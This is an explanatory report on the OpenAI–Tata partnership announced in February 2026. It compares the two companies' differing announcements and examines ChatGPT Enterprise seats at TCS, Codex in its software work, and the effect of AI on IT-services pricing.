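# The OpenAI–Tata partnership of February 2026 beyond data centres: staff software, joint sales and training

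## The companies, the products and the two announcements

In February 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and the Tata Group, one of India's largest conglomerates, announced a partnership. Its best-known part is a data centre deal in which HyperVault, a business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), will develop 100 megawatts of capacity in India, with OpenAI as its first customer and an option to reach 1 gigawatt. Tata employees are also to get ChatGPT at work, and TCS engineers are to use Codex, OpenAI's software for writing code. The announcements also cover products the two companies would build and sell together, professional certificates, and a training programme for young Indians. Neither company appears to have published the contract. Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from two announcements, one from each side, which were published a day apart and do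 not match.

### The companies

OpenAI develops AI models and sells individuals and businesses access to them. Sam Altman is its chief executive. One of the terms with Tata involves the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

The name "Tata" covers several things. The Tata Group is a collection of separately run companies, and Tata Sons is their holding company. NDTV's *Tata Trusts Infighting Over Board Seats* lists its stakes in carmaking, steel, power, hotels, consumer goods, telecommunications and chemicals. Tata Trusts, a philanthropic body, owns about 66 per cent of Tata Sons. "Tata Group employees" therefore work for many different employers, and a statement about what "Tata Group" plans doesn't specify which of them will buy anything. In February, TCS was the only one of these employers that either side named.

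N. Chandrasekaran, whom both companies quoted, chairs Tata Sons and TCS, where he was previously chief executive for eight years, according to a market commentary carried by the brokerage Zerodha. In August 2026 he said he would not seek another term at Tata Sons, citing a lack of support from the board, as Kalra and Monnappa reported in *Chair of India's Tata to step down after tension with controlling charity*. In September Tata Sons announced that he would stay for five more years. IANS's *Tata Sons confirms N Chandrasekaran's reappointment as Chairman for another 5 years* (2026) presented the decision as the start of a possible showdown with Tata Trusts.

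TCS is the most relevant part of the group here. It says it dates from 1968 and has staff in 55 countries. IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026) describes it as India's largest IT services provider, with 598,056 employees on 30 September 2026. Revenue for the three months to that date was 73,188 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), or about $7.6 billion.

An IT services company such as TCS mostly sells the work of its staff on other organisations' computer systems. Under a June 2026 contract, for example, the insurer Canada Life hired TCS to modernise and then run the IT behind its European operations. According to Business Today's *TCS bags multi million euro AI led IT transformation deal* (2026), the job covers data centres, core infrastructure, employees' computing and the maintenance of software throughout its life. TCS does this kind of work for banks, retailers,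 hospitals, manufacturers and public bodies, and it also has some software products of its own. A firm that installs another company's technology and connects it to a client's existing systems is called a systems integrator.

This gives TCS two roles in the partnership. It is a customer, with a very large number of office workers and programmers who could use OpenAI's products. It can also bring in other customers, because a bank that already pays TCS to run its systems may well ask TCS which AI to install. OpenAI earns revenue both from licences TCS buys for its own staff and from those clients buy on its advice, but TCS is likely to earn revenue only from the client sales.

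### The products

ChatGPT Enterprise is OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for large organisations. The employer buys it and manages it centrally, and each employee who uses it needs a licence, or "seat". Tata uses the name "Enterprise ChatGPT" in its release, presumably for the same product.

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Codex is OpenAI's agent for software work. An engineer gives it a task, and it writes, tests and reviews code.

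In the Tata release, "industry-specific agents" means agents that TCS and OpenAI would design for the work of a particular industry. Neither company gave an example in February, but an insurer's agent might read a claim, look up the policy and draft a decision for a person to approve. "Joint go-to-market", also from the release, means marketing and selling to customers together.

### Two texts, a day apart

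On 18 February, at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, OpenAI (2026) launched a national programme with a page headed "Introducing OpenAI for India". Tata is the first partner on the page and gets the most space, but the page also covers universities, OpenAI's other Indian customers and plans for new offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru. On 19 February, Tata Group (2026) issued a release from Mumbai that covers only the partnership, and TCS put the same text on its own site.

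| Term | OpenAI, 18 February 2026 | Tata Group, 19 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for employees | Tata Group "plans to deploy" ChatGPT Enterprise across its employees over several years, starting with hundreds of thousands at TCS | "Several thousand" group employees "will get access"; no period given |
| Codex | TCS "intends to use" it to standardise software development across teams | TCS "will leverage" it to improve the results of software engineering |
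| Industry-specific agents | Absent | OpenAI and TCS "will come together to build" them |
| Joint sales | Absent | The two "will jointly enable" businesses in India and abroad to adopt AI; TCS will install and scale OpenAI's platforms for its customers |
| Certificates | OpenAI "will expand" its certification scheme in India, with TCS as the first participating organisation outside the United States | Absent |
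| Youth programme | Absent, except for a remark in Chandrasekaran's quotation | TCS and the OpenAI Foundation "will collaborate" on training, with the aim of improving the livelihoods of at least one million young Indians |

Only the first two rows have an entry on both sides, and even there the companies gave very different numbers of employees.

OpenAI's announcement does not mention anything that TCS would sell, including OpenAI's products, which TCS would take to its own clients. The section on business use has the word "beyond" in its heading, in reference to the Tata companies, and mentions transformation "at global scale", but it then lists other Indian companies that already had partnerships with OpenAI, including HCLTech, a competitor of TCS. The youth programme and the plan for OpenAI and TCS to transform industries appear only in Chandrasekaran's quotation, which includes a promise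 to "skill India's youth".

Tata's announcement left out the certificates. This is the odder omission, since Tata was the first organisation outside the United States to join the scheme, and companies usually like to announce that.

OpenAI and Tata probably did not disagree about what they had agreed. Tata's release names OpenAI as one of the parties making the announcement and quotes Altman referring to the partnership with Tata. OpenAI's page quotes Chandrasekaran in almost the same words as Tata's release does (the collaboration is "strategic" in OpenAI's version and "deep" in Tata's). The two companies evidently had some contact over the wording.

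More likely, they were writing for different readers. OpenAI's page is in its "Global Affairs" section and is about what a whole country stands to gain, so a sales arrangement with one IT company would be out of place there. TCS's investors care more about new things to sell than about staff certificates. OpenAI's page may omit the youth programme simply because TCS's partner in it is the OpenAI Foundation, not the company that published the page. All of this is inference from the texts.

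Whatever the reason for the gaps, they affect how far each term can be relied on. Only Tata's announcement described the joint sales, industry-specific agents and youth programme, and only OpenAI's described the certificates.

### What the verbs commit anyone to

OpenAI words the two shared terms cautiously, saying that Tata Group "plans to deploy" ChatGPT Enterprise and TCS "intends to use" Codex. These statements could be accurate when published even if the companies later dropped their plans. OpenAI, the seller, is also describing plans that the buyers would have to carry out.

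Tata Group wrote "will" throughout, which sounds firmer. Employees "will get access" and TCS "will leverage" Codex. Tata is the party that has to act, so its statement, unlike a plan, could turn out to be false. That would be hard to show, though, because Tata gave no date for the access and "several thousand" has no exact value. Three thousand seats would arguably be enough, in a group whose IT company alone employs almost 600,000 people. An employee who has a seat but never opens ChatGPT would also count as having access. The Codex statement is even easier to satisfy, since it would be true if a single team used the software.

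The youth programme has the largest number in either announcement and the least firm wording. Its "objective" is to improve the livelihoods of one million young people, but Tata gave no measure for livelihoods, so the programme could train a million people and still miss the objective. TCS and the Foundation said they would collaborate, which they could do without reaching a million people.

In its list of terms, Tata says that HyperVault and OpenAI "have agreed" to a multi-year partnership on the data centre, but it describes all the other terms in the future tense. This difference may be an accident of drafting and is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the infrastructure terms being further along than the others on the day of the announcement.

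The announcement's noncommittal verbs give the public little to hold the companies to, but they don't show what the companies owe each other. A press release is not normally a contract, and any duties between OpenAI and TCS come from whatever they signed. That document could set a minimum number of seats, a price per seat and penalties for falling short, and both companies could have good commercial reasons to keep those terms private. It could equally be a loose framework under which TCS orders seats as it wants them. TCS was more exact when it announced a partnership with OpenAI's rival Anthropic in June 2026, giving a figure of 50,000 staff, according to IANS's *TCS to empower 50,000 associates with Claude AI* (2026).

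Some press coverage dropped the caution of the original wording. Capacity's *OpenAI for India involves Tata Group partnership to accelerate AI* (2026), which follows OpenAI's page closely, changed "intends to use" to "will also use". AdTech Today's *Tata Group And OpenAI Partner To Advance AI Infrastructure And Enterprise Adoption* went much further, stating that thousands of employees "have been granted access" and that TCS "has also adopted" Codex. Neither announcement supports these claims, because both companies described only future plans.

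### The stock exchange filing

TCS is listed on India's two main stock exchanges, the National Stock Exchange and BSE, and companies often disclose the concrete terms of a deal in exchange filings. TCS wrote to both exchanges about the partnership on 19 February, under the reference TCS/PR/SE/68/2025-26. HDFC SKY's *TCS Advances AI Push With OpenAI Partnership to Build Infrastructure* (2026), a stockbroker's account of the filing, lists the same terms as the Tata release. The account mentions no price, delivery dates, minimum volumes or exclusivity in either direction.

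The likely reason is that the filing was the press release. The Free Press Journal's *Tata Group, TCS & OpenAI Announce 100MW AI Infrastructure Partnership* (2026) says that TCS disclosed the partnership in an exchange filing, and cites the company's press release as its only source. Four days later, TCS (2026) disclosed another partnership, with the software company ServiceNow, by sending the exchanges a short letter that called the attached press release "self-explanatory".

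On 9 March 2026, by contrast, TCS gave the exchanges specific terms when it reported that an affiliate of the American investment firm TPG had taken 49 per cent of HyperVault. TCS's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026) lists the sum HyperVault received (about 1.99 billion rupees), the number of shares in each of three classes, and the dates of the original agreement and completion. It also includes answers to a set list of questions, such as whether the buyer has ties to the group that controls TCS.

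Indian rules allow for this difference. In 2023, SEBI, the country's securities regulator, described two classes of event. A listed company must disclose events in the first class, which automatically count as material. For events in the second, it applies its own test of materiality to decide what to disclose. A partnership to use and sell software most likely belongs in the second class, which would have given TCS some discretion over how much to tell investors about ChatGPT seats and joint sales.

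Investors reacted little to the filing. By early afternoon on 19 February, TCS's shares were up 2.60 rupees, or about 0.1 per cent, according to HDFC SKY. This is weak evidence of what the terms are worth, because OpenAI had published its own account the day before and the price may already have reflected it.

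## ChatGPT Enterprise for Tata employees

OpenAI said "hundreds of thousands" of TCS employees would get ChatGPT at work, and called this one of the largest enterprise AI deployments in the world. Tata said "several thousand" employees across the group would get it. These are the only public figures, and neither company appears to have published a seat count since February. The evidence is therefore limited to these statements, some arithmetic, and what TCS executives have told investors and journalists.

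### The numbers against TCS's workforce

Sudeep Kunnumal, TCS's head of HR, said the company had 584,519 employees on 31 March 2026 (*Financial Results Q4 & Full Year FY 2026 Conference Call*, 2026). "Hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000 people, or about a third of that workforce. "Several thousand" is less precise, but would ordinarily mean no more than one or two percent of it.

| Seats | Share of 584,519 employees | Phrase it fits |
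|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.5% | "several thousand" |
| 5,000 | 0.9% | "several thousand" |
| 9,000 | 1.5% | "several thousand", at a stretch |
| 200,000 | 34% | "hundreds of thousands", at the least |
| 300,000 | 51% | "hundreds of thousands" |

The share of staff covered changes little with the headcount used. The March figure covers only permanent staff. TCS's *Business Responsibility and Sustainability Report* (2026) adds 32,918 people who work on direct contracts or through third parties, for a total of 617,437, and 200,000 seats would cover 32 per cent of them. The share would be 33 per cent on the September headcount.

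Tata's figure of 5,000 seats would not have covered the campus graduates who joined TCS in a single quarter, let alone its existing staff. Kunnumal said in July that 14,000 such graduates had joined in the previous quarter, according to TCS's *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026).

OpenAI's number is large but not implausible. In TCS's *Letter from CEO* for FY2026, K. Krithivasan wrote that over 270,000 employees had advanced AI skills and that more than 281,000 had taken part in a company hackathon. Giving everyone in either group a seat would be enough to match OpenAI's number. However, TCS hasn't connected these figures to ChatGPT, and it sets its own standard for "advanced" skills.

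### How to reconcile the two figures

A company that expected 200,000 seats would not normally describe them as several thousand. The two statements are technically compatible, since any group of 200,000 people includes several thousand.

Tata's figure of several thousand may cover only the first batch of seats, but Tata didn't describe it that way, even though it assigned the first 100 megawatts of the data centre to an "initial phase" in the same release. The size is plausible for an opening month or a pilot, since TCS would add about 5,600 seats a month if it handed out 200,000 evenly over three years. But OpenAI's "starting with" applies to the hundreds of thousands, which makes them the first stage, before the rest of the group, so Tata's several thousand would have to be an even earlier stage.

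The verbs would fit better if Tata's smaller number were a firm order and OpenAI's larger one an ambition, since the smaller number goes with "will" and the larger with "plans". In April TCS's chief operating officer, Aarthi Subramanian, made a similar distinction between the terms, perhaps unintentionally. She told analysts that the data centre deal came with "a committed capacity" of 100 megawatts, but in the same answer she said only that TCS had made an announcement about using ChatGPT Enterprise. This evidence is thin, because neither company has mentioned an order for seats and Tata also used "will" for terms with no number attached.

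TCS may also have been careful because it is a listed company. HDFC SKY's account of its stock exchange filing also gives the smaller figure, saying that several thousand employees "are expected to gain access". If TCS told shareholders about hundreds of thousands of seats, it might later have to explain why it bought fewer. Caution would explain why TCS left out OpenAI's number, but not why it gave a smaller one, since it could have given no figure or said only that the rollout would happen in phases. Caution is therefore more convincing when combined with the firm-order reading, in which TCS reported the part it was sure of and left OpenAI to state the larger ambition.

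Two other explanations are less likely. "Tata Group employees" might mean staff outside TCS, whose engineers the release mentions in its next sentence as users of Codex. In that case the two companies were counting different people. But TCS belongs to the group, and in April Subramanian spoke of ChatGPT Enterprise as a product for TCS's own use. Alternatively, someone may have left "hundred" out of "several hundred thousand". If so, nobody corrected it. The Japanese version of the release, TCS's *タタ・グループと OpenAI、インドおよび世界において AI変革の推進を目指し、パートナーシップを締結* (2026), also has "several thousand people", although a translator would have copied the mistake.

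Most likely, Tata was confident about a few thousand seats in February, and the larger figure was a hope for later years, held by both companies or by OpenAI alone. Tata has publicly promised no more than "several thousand" seats.

### What the employer is buying

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Intros ChatGPT for Enterprises* (2023) lists the features that distinguished it from the consumer version at the time. Users got faster access to GPT-4 without usage limits, room for longer documents, and tools for analysing data, while most of the other additions were for IT departments.

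Administrators can add and remove users in bulk from a console. Single sign-on lets staff log in with their existing work accounts, and domain verification confirms that the employer controls the web domain in its staff's email addresses. A company of TCS's size could hardly manage without these features. IANS reported in October that attrition in TCS's IT services business was 13.3 per cent over the previous twelve months. Applied to the whole workforce, that rate would mean about 80,000 departures a year. If those people had been using personal ChatGPT accounts for work, they would have taken their conversations with them, and TCS could not have shut the accounts.

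The data terms probably matter more to TCS than any of the tools. At launch, OpenAI promised not to train its models on a customer's business data or conversations. It encrypted conversations in storage and in transit, and the product met SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer information.

TCS has more reason than most employers to care about this, because much of the material its employees work with belongs to other companies. TCS reports that exports bring in 94.1 per cent of its turnover. That work consists largely of building and running systems for foreign companies. According to the same document, an American appeals court upheld $56 million in compensatory damages and $112 million in exemplary damages against TCS, in a case that a competitor, Computer Sciences Corporation (now DXC), brought over alleged misuse of trade secrets. TCS had asked the US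 Supreme Court to take the case. The dispute wasn't about chatbots, but given that history, TCS is unlikely to let staff paste client code wherever they like.

A bank may accept OpenAI's promise not to train on the bank's records but still object to TCS sharing them with OpenAI. TCS would need the bank's agreement to share them, whatever the terms of TCS's own licence.

ChatGPT Enterprise has changed a great deal since 2023. By September 2026, the cloud provider AWS was offering its customers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model accepts up to a million tokens at once, very roughly 750,000 English words. According to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), customers can set up Codex and ChatGPT Work to run on Astra through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting AI models. This lets an employer that already keeps its systems with Amazon apply the security controls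 it uses there. OpenAI was also adding plugins that let Astra operate common business applications through a web browser.

It isn't clear whether Tata's seats include ChatGPT Work. Neither February announcement lists the tools that come with a seat, and any such list would probably go out of date during a rollout lasting several years. The shift from chatbots that answer questions to software that takes actions still matters for Tata. Asking a chatbot to summarise an expense policy creates little risk, but software that can open the expenses system and file a claim needs permission to do so, and someone at the company has to decide who may give it.

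It is also unclear where the software runs. OpenAI wrote that the HyperVault capacity would let its most advanced models run inside India and meet requirements that a customer's data stay in the country (data residency), but it mentioned this in connection with government and other critical work. Neither company has indicated that Tata employees' conversations will be processed there.

### From licence to daily use

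Neither company has described how TCS gets from having licences to having staff use ChatGPT every day, so the steps below are those any large employer has to take, applied to what TCS has disclosed about itself.

TCS should probably assign seats by client project, rather than by department as many companies could, since each client may have its own rules about which tools can be used with its data. A team working for a retailer that has approved ChatGPT could start at once, while a team working for a bank waits for the bank's lawyers. Internal departments such as HR and finance would be easier, because most of their documents belong to TCS.

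The rollout may well have started in HR. Kunnumal told analysts in April that TCS acts as its own "customer zero", trying out AI in HR before deploying it elsewhere. His examples included an assistant that answers questions about HR policy in several languages and an automated interviewer that assesses job applicants' technical skills. He didn't name the models behind them, which could be OpenAI's or another company's.

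The next step is to connect ChatGPT to the company's own information. Without that connection, it can work only with what it learned in training, what it finds online and what the employee types or uploads. Suppose an employee in Pune asks how much parental leave she has left. ChatGPT can explain Indian law, but it needs TCS's leave policy and her own record to answer her question.

When a company connects its data to ChatGPT, it has to control what each employee can see. The employee in Pune should be able to see her own leave record and nobody else's. An engineer on one bank's project must not be able to retrieve documents from a rival bank's project, even if both sets of files sit on the same TCS server. In many companies, employees can already open files they shouldn't, but they rarely find them. A tool that searches everything at once makes those files much easier to find, so an employer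 usually has to correct its access settings before it connects anything.

TCS is best prepared for the training step. Its employees logged 69 million hours of learning in FY2026, or about 118 hours each, and over 100,000 of them had used an AI "learning coach". TCS has not said how many of those hours were about ChatGPT.

Finally, the employer has to find out whether people use what it has paid for. ChatGPT Enterprise has included usage analytics since its launch. A company could truthfully publish any of several figures and can choose whichever sounds best. In an invented example, TCS might buy 200,000 seats, assign 50,000 of them to named people and find that 20,000 people log in during an average week.

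Even heavy use doesn't prove that the tool is worth its price. In April, Subramanian told analysts that TCS's clients had invested in AI tools but had "not yet reaped the expected productivity benefits". TCS sells services meant to fix that, but it could have the same problem with its own ChatGPT seats. Neither OpenAI nor TCS has published any measure of time saved or quality gained from ChatGPT at TCS.

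### What TCS has disclosed since February

The April earnings call was investors' first chance to ask about the rollout. Subramanian mentioned ChatGPT Enterprise twice and gave no number either time. In her prepared remarks, she repeated the terms of the February release, beginning with ChatGPT for "Tata group employees". She mentioned it again when an HSBC analyst asked what TCS's partnerships with AI companies consisted of, listing TCS's own use of their products as one of four kinds of collaboration.

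Samir Seksaria, the chief financial officer, came closest to giving a cost. He said on the same call that TCS had increased its investment in partnerships, naming OpenAI, the chipmaker AMD and ServiceNow. Together with extra spending on client events and other marketing, this reduced the quarter's operating margin by half a percentage point, or about $38 million on revenue of $7.62 billion. But that sum covers several partners, and Seksaria said the investment was meant to improve what TCS offers clients and to sell them more. He did not mention staff licences, so the figure can't be used to estimate the number of seats.

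Krithivasan's letter to shareholders says that in FY2026 TCS "democratised AI access for all associates", the company's word for employees. He almost certainly meant tools other than ChatGPT Enterprise, or a mixture of them, because TCS would otherwise have had to issue more than half a million ChatGPT Enterprise seats in the six weeks between the announcement and the end of the financial year. The letter mentions OpenAI only once, in a list of companies with which TCS had expanded its collaboration.

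Nobody mentioned OpenAI or ChatGPT on the July earnings call, either in prepared remarks or in answers to analysts. This proves little by itself, since executives use these calls to present the quarter's news and the OpenAI partnership was five months old. The omission is more notable because TCS does publish such figures for competing products. Krithivasan repeated the figure of 50,000 for Anthropic's Claude on the same call, and The Pioneer's *Indian firms move from AI experimenting to core integration* (2026) quotes him as saying that over 100,000 employees had Microsoft 365 Copilot.

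The lack of a published figure for how many TCS employees have ChatGPT Enterprise counts somewhat against a large early rollout, such as 100,000 people by the summer, because both companies would have had reason to advertise one. OpenAI had already described the plan as one of the world's largest, and TCS wants clients to see it as an expert user of AI. The missing figure doesn't rule out a large rollout, since it may be confidential under the contract, or TCS may be waiting to announce a rounder number. A small number of seats in December 2026 wouldn't mean that the plan had failed, because OpenAI spoke of a rollout over several years.

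The October statements add little about staff use of ChatGPT Enterprise. In the comments IANS quoted with the quarterly results, Krithivasan discussed business growth and new deals with Porsche and Best Buy. A few days later, in Business Standard's *No impact of Tata Sons board tussle on TCS* (2026), an interviewer asked Subramanian how far TCS had come in the year since it announced its ambition to lead in AI services. She pointed to annualised AI revenue, which had risen from $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion, and to progress at HyperVault. Both concern what TCS sells, and she did not mention the software its own staff use.

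OpenAI has not disclosed any more either. Its partner directory page, *Tata Consultancy Services (TCS)*, presents TCS as a firm that helps other organisations adopt OpenAI's technology. The page mentions employee productivity as something TCS can improve for clients, but does not mention seats at TCS itself.

No seat count or usage figure turned up in a search of the two February announcements, the April and July calls, Krithivasan's letter, the opening of the sustainability report, OpenAI's partner page, the October interview and news coverage. If TCS has given one, it is most likely in the October earnings call or the main body of the FY2026 annual report.

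These statements also name no Tata company other than TCS as a user of ChatGPT Enterprise. The group's steelmaker or hotel business would presumably decide for itself whether the seats were worth paying for. Many of their employees work in plants, kitchens and showrooms, where a chatbot licence may be of little use. OpenAI's phrase about deploying ChatGPT Enterprise across Tata Group's employees is therefore hard to take literally, and TCS, where most people work at a computer, is the natural place to begin. After the end of FY2026, Tata Group summarised the OpenAI partnership on its web page about TCS. The summary mentioned innovation across the group's companies, joint work for other businesses and the data centre, but not ChatGPT.

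## Codex in TCS's software work

OpenAI described the Codex part of the partnership in one sentence, saying that TCS "intends to use" the agent to "standardize AI-native software development across teams". A tool that shortens software work affects both how an IT services company writes code and what the company can charge.

### From request to reviewed change

In a hypothetical example, an insurer wants customers to be able to attach ten photographs to a claim instead of five. A TCS engineer opens Codex on the project's repository, which holds the program's files and a history of every change to them, and describes the new limit. A good request also includes a way to tell when the job is done: ten photographs upload, an eleventh produces an error message, and the rest of the page stays the same.

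Codex searches the repository for the relevant code and may find the limit of five in both the web page and the server behind it. It also reads any standing instructions from the team, such as how to run the tests and which folders to leave alone, which are often in a text file called AGENTS.md. It then edits the files, either on the engineer's computer or in an isolated copy on a remote server, and runs the tests. If a test fails, perhaps because ten photographs are too large for the server, Codex reads the error, revises the code and tries again. Earlier coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines and left the engineer to test and revise the code.

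The result is usually a pull request, a proposed set of changes that shows every line added or removed. A second engineer reads it and approves it, rejects it or asks for corrections, which Codex can make. The reviewer might know that the insurer's phone app has its own limit of five, set in a separate repository that Codex couldn't access. Once approved, the change is merged into the main code and goes out in the insurer's next release.

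Companies also use Codex for work other than building new features. OpenAI's *Scaling Codex to enterprises worldwide* (2026) reports that Cisco uses it to understand large, interconnected repositories, Virgin Atlantic to test more of its code, and Rakuten to respond to incidents. These uses resemble much of TCS's business, in which engineers maintain old systems that other people wrote.

### What there is to standardise

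OpenAI didn't explain "standardize". It is more realistic to expect TCS teams to follow one process with several tools than to expect every team to use Codex, which is the simplest reading of the word. TCS can't decide alone that every team will use Codex, because its engineers often work inside a client's systems with the client's tools. TCS also has licences for Anthropic's Claude. On TCS's July earnings call, Subramanian said businesses were combining the agents in tools they had already bought with agents built for their own context. In April, TCS described a similar "Human + AI" model that brings together leading tools for each type of service and gives clients a framework for using them consistently.

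A common process would probably start with the instruction files. If each team writes its own, Codex will follow different rules on different projects, and engineers who change projects will have to learn new ones. TCS could supply a template and let teams add client-specific rules. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links configuration files of this kind, kept with the code, to a smaller decline in quality after teams adopt coding agents.

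Tests may need more work, since Codex can check its changes only against tests that already exist or that it writes itself. Old systems often have few tests, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both. One sensible rule would be for engineers to record the old system's behaviour in tests they have checked themselves before an agent changes anything. Review rules would set out who may approve an agent's work and whether code that moves money needs a second reviewer.

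TCS needs each client's permission to use Codex on the client's code, as it does to put client records into ChatGPT. The two sides would have to agree which repositories Codex may open, whose account it runs under and who pays if it introduces a fault. TCS can standardise how its teams request permission and record the response, but clients will give different answers.

This work involves more than handing out licences. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on Codex usage data, argues that the value of agents depends on whether organisations can redesign their workflows, responsibilities and reviews around them. TCS's competitors have the same aim. In April Cognizant (2026) said it was embedding Codex across its Software Engineering Group to make it a "standardized capability".

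### How many engineers use it

A search found no figure for how many TCS engineers use Codex. The clearest sign of progress is that OpenAI wrote about TCS's use of Codex as a future step in February and as current in April. In April it named TCS among seven partners that would bring Codex to other companies, and wrote that these partners "are also using Codex internally". That statement covers all seven firms together, so it doesn't show how widely TCS had adopted Codex.

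TCS itself has said less about Codex. Tata's release included it in the OpenAI partnership, but Subramanian left it out when she listed the partnership's terms on the April call, and nobody mentioned it on the July call.

According to Rediff's *Cognizant Forms OpenAI Frontier Capability Group With 25,000 Professionals* (2026), Cognizant formed a group of 25,000 people to deliver OpenAI products, including Codex and ChatGPT, to clients. They may not all write code with Codex, so the figure is not a count of Codex users. A comparable figure from TCS would at least show how many people it had assigned to the work.

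### Faster code, slower review

TCS's best published result for AI in software work comes from a British retailer. In April Subramanian said that TCS had cut the retailer's "deployment cycle time" by about 40 per cent by using agents to turn loose requirements into structured specifications, and then to write, test and deploy the code. She didn't attribute the result to Codex or name any other tool, and she was speaking only seven weeks after the OpenAI announcement. She didn't define the cycle either. A team can finish sooner by waiting less between steps, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean 40 per cent less work.

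Research on coding agents suggests that the distinction matters. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one software company over two years. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by the pull requests each engineer merged per month. The company did not limit seats or spending on AI coding tools, so the study treats its results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect. Even at this company, reviewers could not keep up, as the title indicates.

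A larger dataset shows a similar pattern. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites records that the analytics company Faros AI collected automatically from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. The data are observational, so other changes at the same companies may explain part of the increase.

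Outside companies, too, the gains are smaller in released software than in code written. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports an analysis by Demirer and colleagues of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for hosting code. With autonomous agents, commits (saved changes) rose by 180 per cent but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Randomised trials inside companies have had mixed results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of such tools, notes that some earlier trials found no significant change in merged pull requests and another found a significant rise.

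TCS's clients pay for working software, so the number of commits is a poor guide to what Codex could save them. If writing code takes 30 per cent of the engineers' time on a project and an agent halves that time, the whole project needs 15 per cent less work. The reduction is smaller if review takes longer.

### Who keeps the saved time

Even a modest saving can reduce revenue for a company that charges for its engineers' time. In February, a week after the OpenAI announcement, Krithivasan said TCS was asking staff to put AI tools first even where this reduced short-term revenue, as Miller reported in *TCS CEO urges faster AI adoption despite potential revenue impact* (2026).

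How much TCS loses depends on the contract. In this invented example, a job takes 100 engineer-days without a coding agent and 60 with one. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) uses the same ratio in an illustration where three engineers do the work of five. Each engineer-day costs TCS $225, and the agent costs $1,000 for the job. Under an outcome contract, the client pays $20,000, plus $12,000 if the software meets an agreed target, such as settling claims a day sooner.

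| Contract (invented figures) | Revenue without agent | Profit without agent | Revenue with agent | Profit with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By time, at $300 a day | $30,000 | $7,500 | $18,000 | $3,500 |
| Fixed price of $30,000 | $30,000 | $7,500 | $30,000 | $15,500 |
| By outcome, target met | $32,000 | $9,500 | $32,000 | $17,500 |
| By outcome, target missed | $20,000 | −$2,500 | $20,000 | $5,500 |

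When TCS bills by time, the client gets nearly all the benefit of the agent. Under a fixed price, TCS keeps the benefit until the client notices and demands a discount. Even then, AI can shrink a company's sales without hurting its profit. If the client gets 25 per cent off at renewal, TCS's revenue falls to $22,500 and its profit to $8,000, which is slightly more than it made before the agent.

The table also assumes that the engineers spend the 40 saved days on other paid work. TCS has to pay them either way, so if they sit idle, the time-based job goes from a profit of $7,500 to a loss of $5,500. TCS's profit therefore depends heavily on how quickly it can find them other paid work.

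TCS uses all three kinds of contract. In July Subramanian said that clients still sometimes asked for time-based work, and that outcome-based commitments were growing fastest in business services such as finance and HR. Krithivasan said about 80 per cent of contracts in that segment were outcome-based, according to *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News. Neither that report nor the April and July calls give an equivalent figure for software engineering, where TCS would use Codex most.

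Outcome contracts can have harsh terms for the supplier. Reuters' sources said HCLTech, a TCS competitor, agreed to work for the German utility E.ON without payment for the first year, with later payments tied to efficiency gains and business results.

### Price cuts and new work

An HSBC analyst asked in July how much of TCS's business had already been through AI price cuts. Krithivasan said this was hard to quantify, but that in most places TCS passed on a productivity gain of around 10 to 15 per cent. Later in the call he described the same 10 to 15 per cent as the gain TCS achieved. The two statements differ, and if both are right, TCS keeps none of the gain. He called the figure a rule of thumb and said the gain came over the whole length of a project, although TCS could promise clients more of it at the start. He did not attribute the gain to Codex.

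Other estimates are higher. Dhruvaraj reported in September that some clients were seeking price cuts of 25 to 30 per cent. In December the brokerage Nomura put clients' AI-related savings at 25 to 40 per cent, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). But Nomura noted that clients typically got 15 to 25 per cent off at renewal before AI. The two ranges differ by 10 to 15 points, the same as Krithivasan's figure. He may have been counting only the extra discount due to AI, though the match could be a coincidence. His figure is also an average over work that AI speeds up to very different degrees, and he had an interest in reassuring investors.

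More than half of TCS's top 200 customers had finished renegotiating contracts over AI efficiency, according to an analysis by the brokerage Kotak Neo. The figure is third-hand, from EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026), which cites NDTV Profit. EconoTimes adds that "those customers" bring in 80 to 85 per cent of revenue, which more plausibly describes all 200 than only those that renegotiated.

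Kotak Neo's figure does not necessarily contradict the Gartner analyst quoted by Dhruvaraj, who said mid-contract renegotiations are "not yet widespread". The analyst was describing the whole market and said most of the activity was among large enterprises, the kind of client likely to be in TCS's top 200. Some of Kotak Neo's cases may also have been ordinary renewals.

The worst may be over if so many large clients have already had their first round of cuts. Kotak Neo expects AI to reduce the revenue of Indian IT companies by about 3 to 3.5 per cent a year until FY2029, with the additional pressure easing after the first round. Nomura expects a drag of 3 to 4 per cent in FY2027 that could start to fade within two to three quarters. Both forecasts depend on clients seeking no further cuts, or smaller ones, as the agents improve.

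TCS's main answer is that clients spend the savings on more work. Krithivasan said in July, before the reports of Kotak Neo's analysis, that customers often responded to a proposed saving with more work for TCS, so revenue was "not significantly impacted". In August he told Reuters that new work had so far offset the pressure from AI, but that future growth would depend on whether TCS could stay ahead of that pressure.

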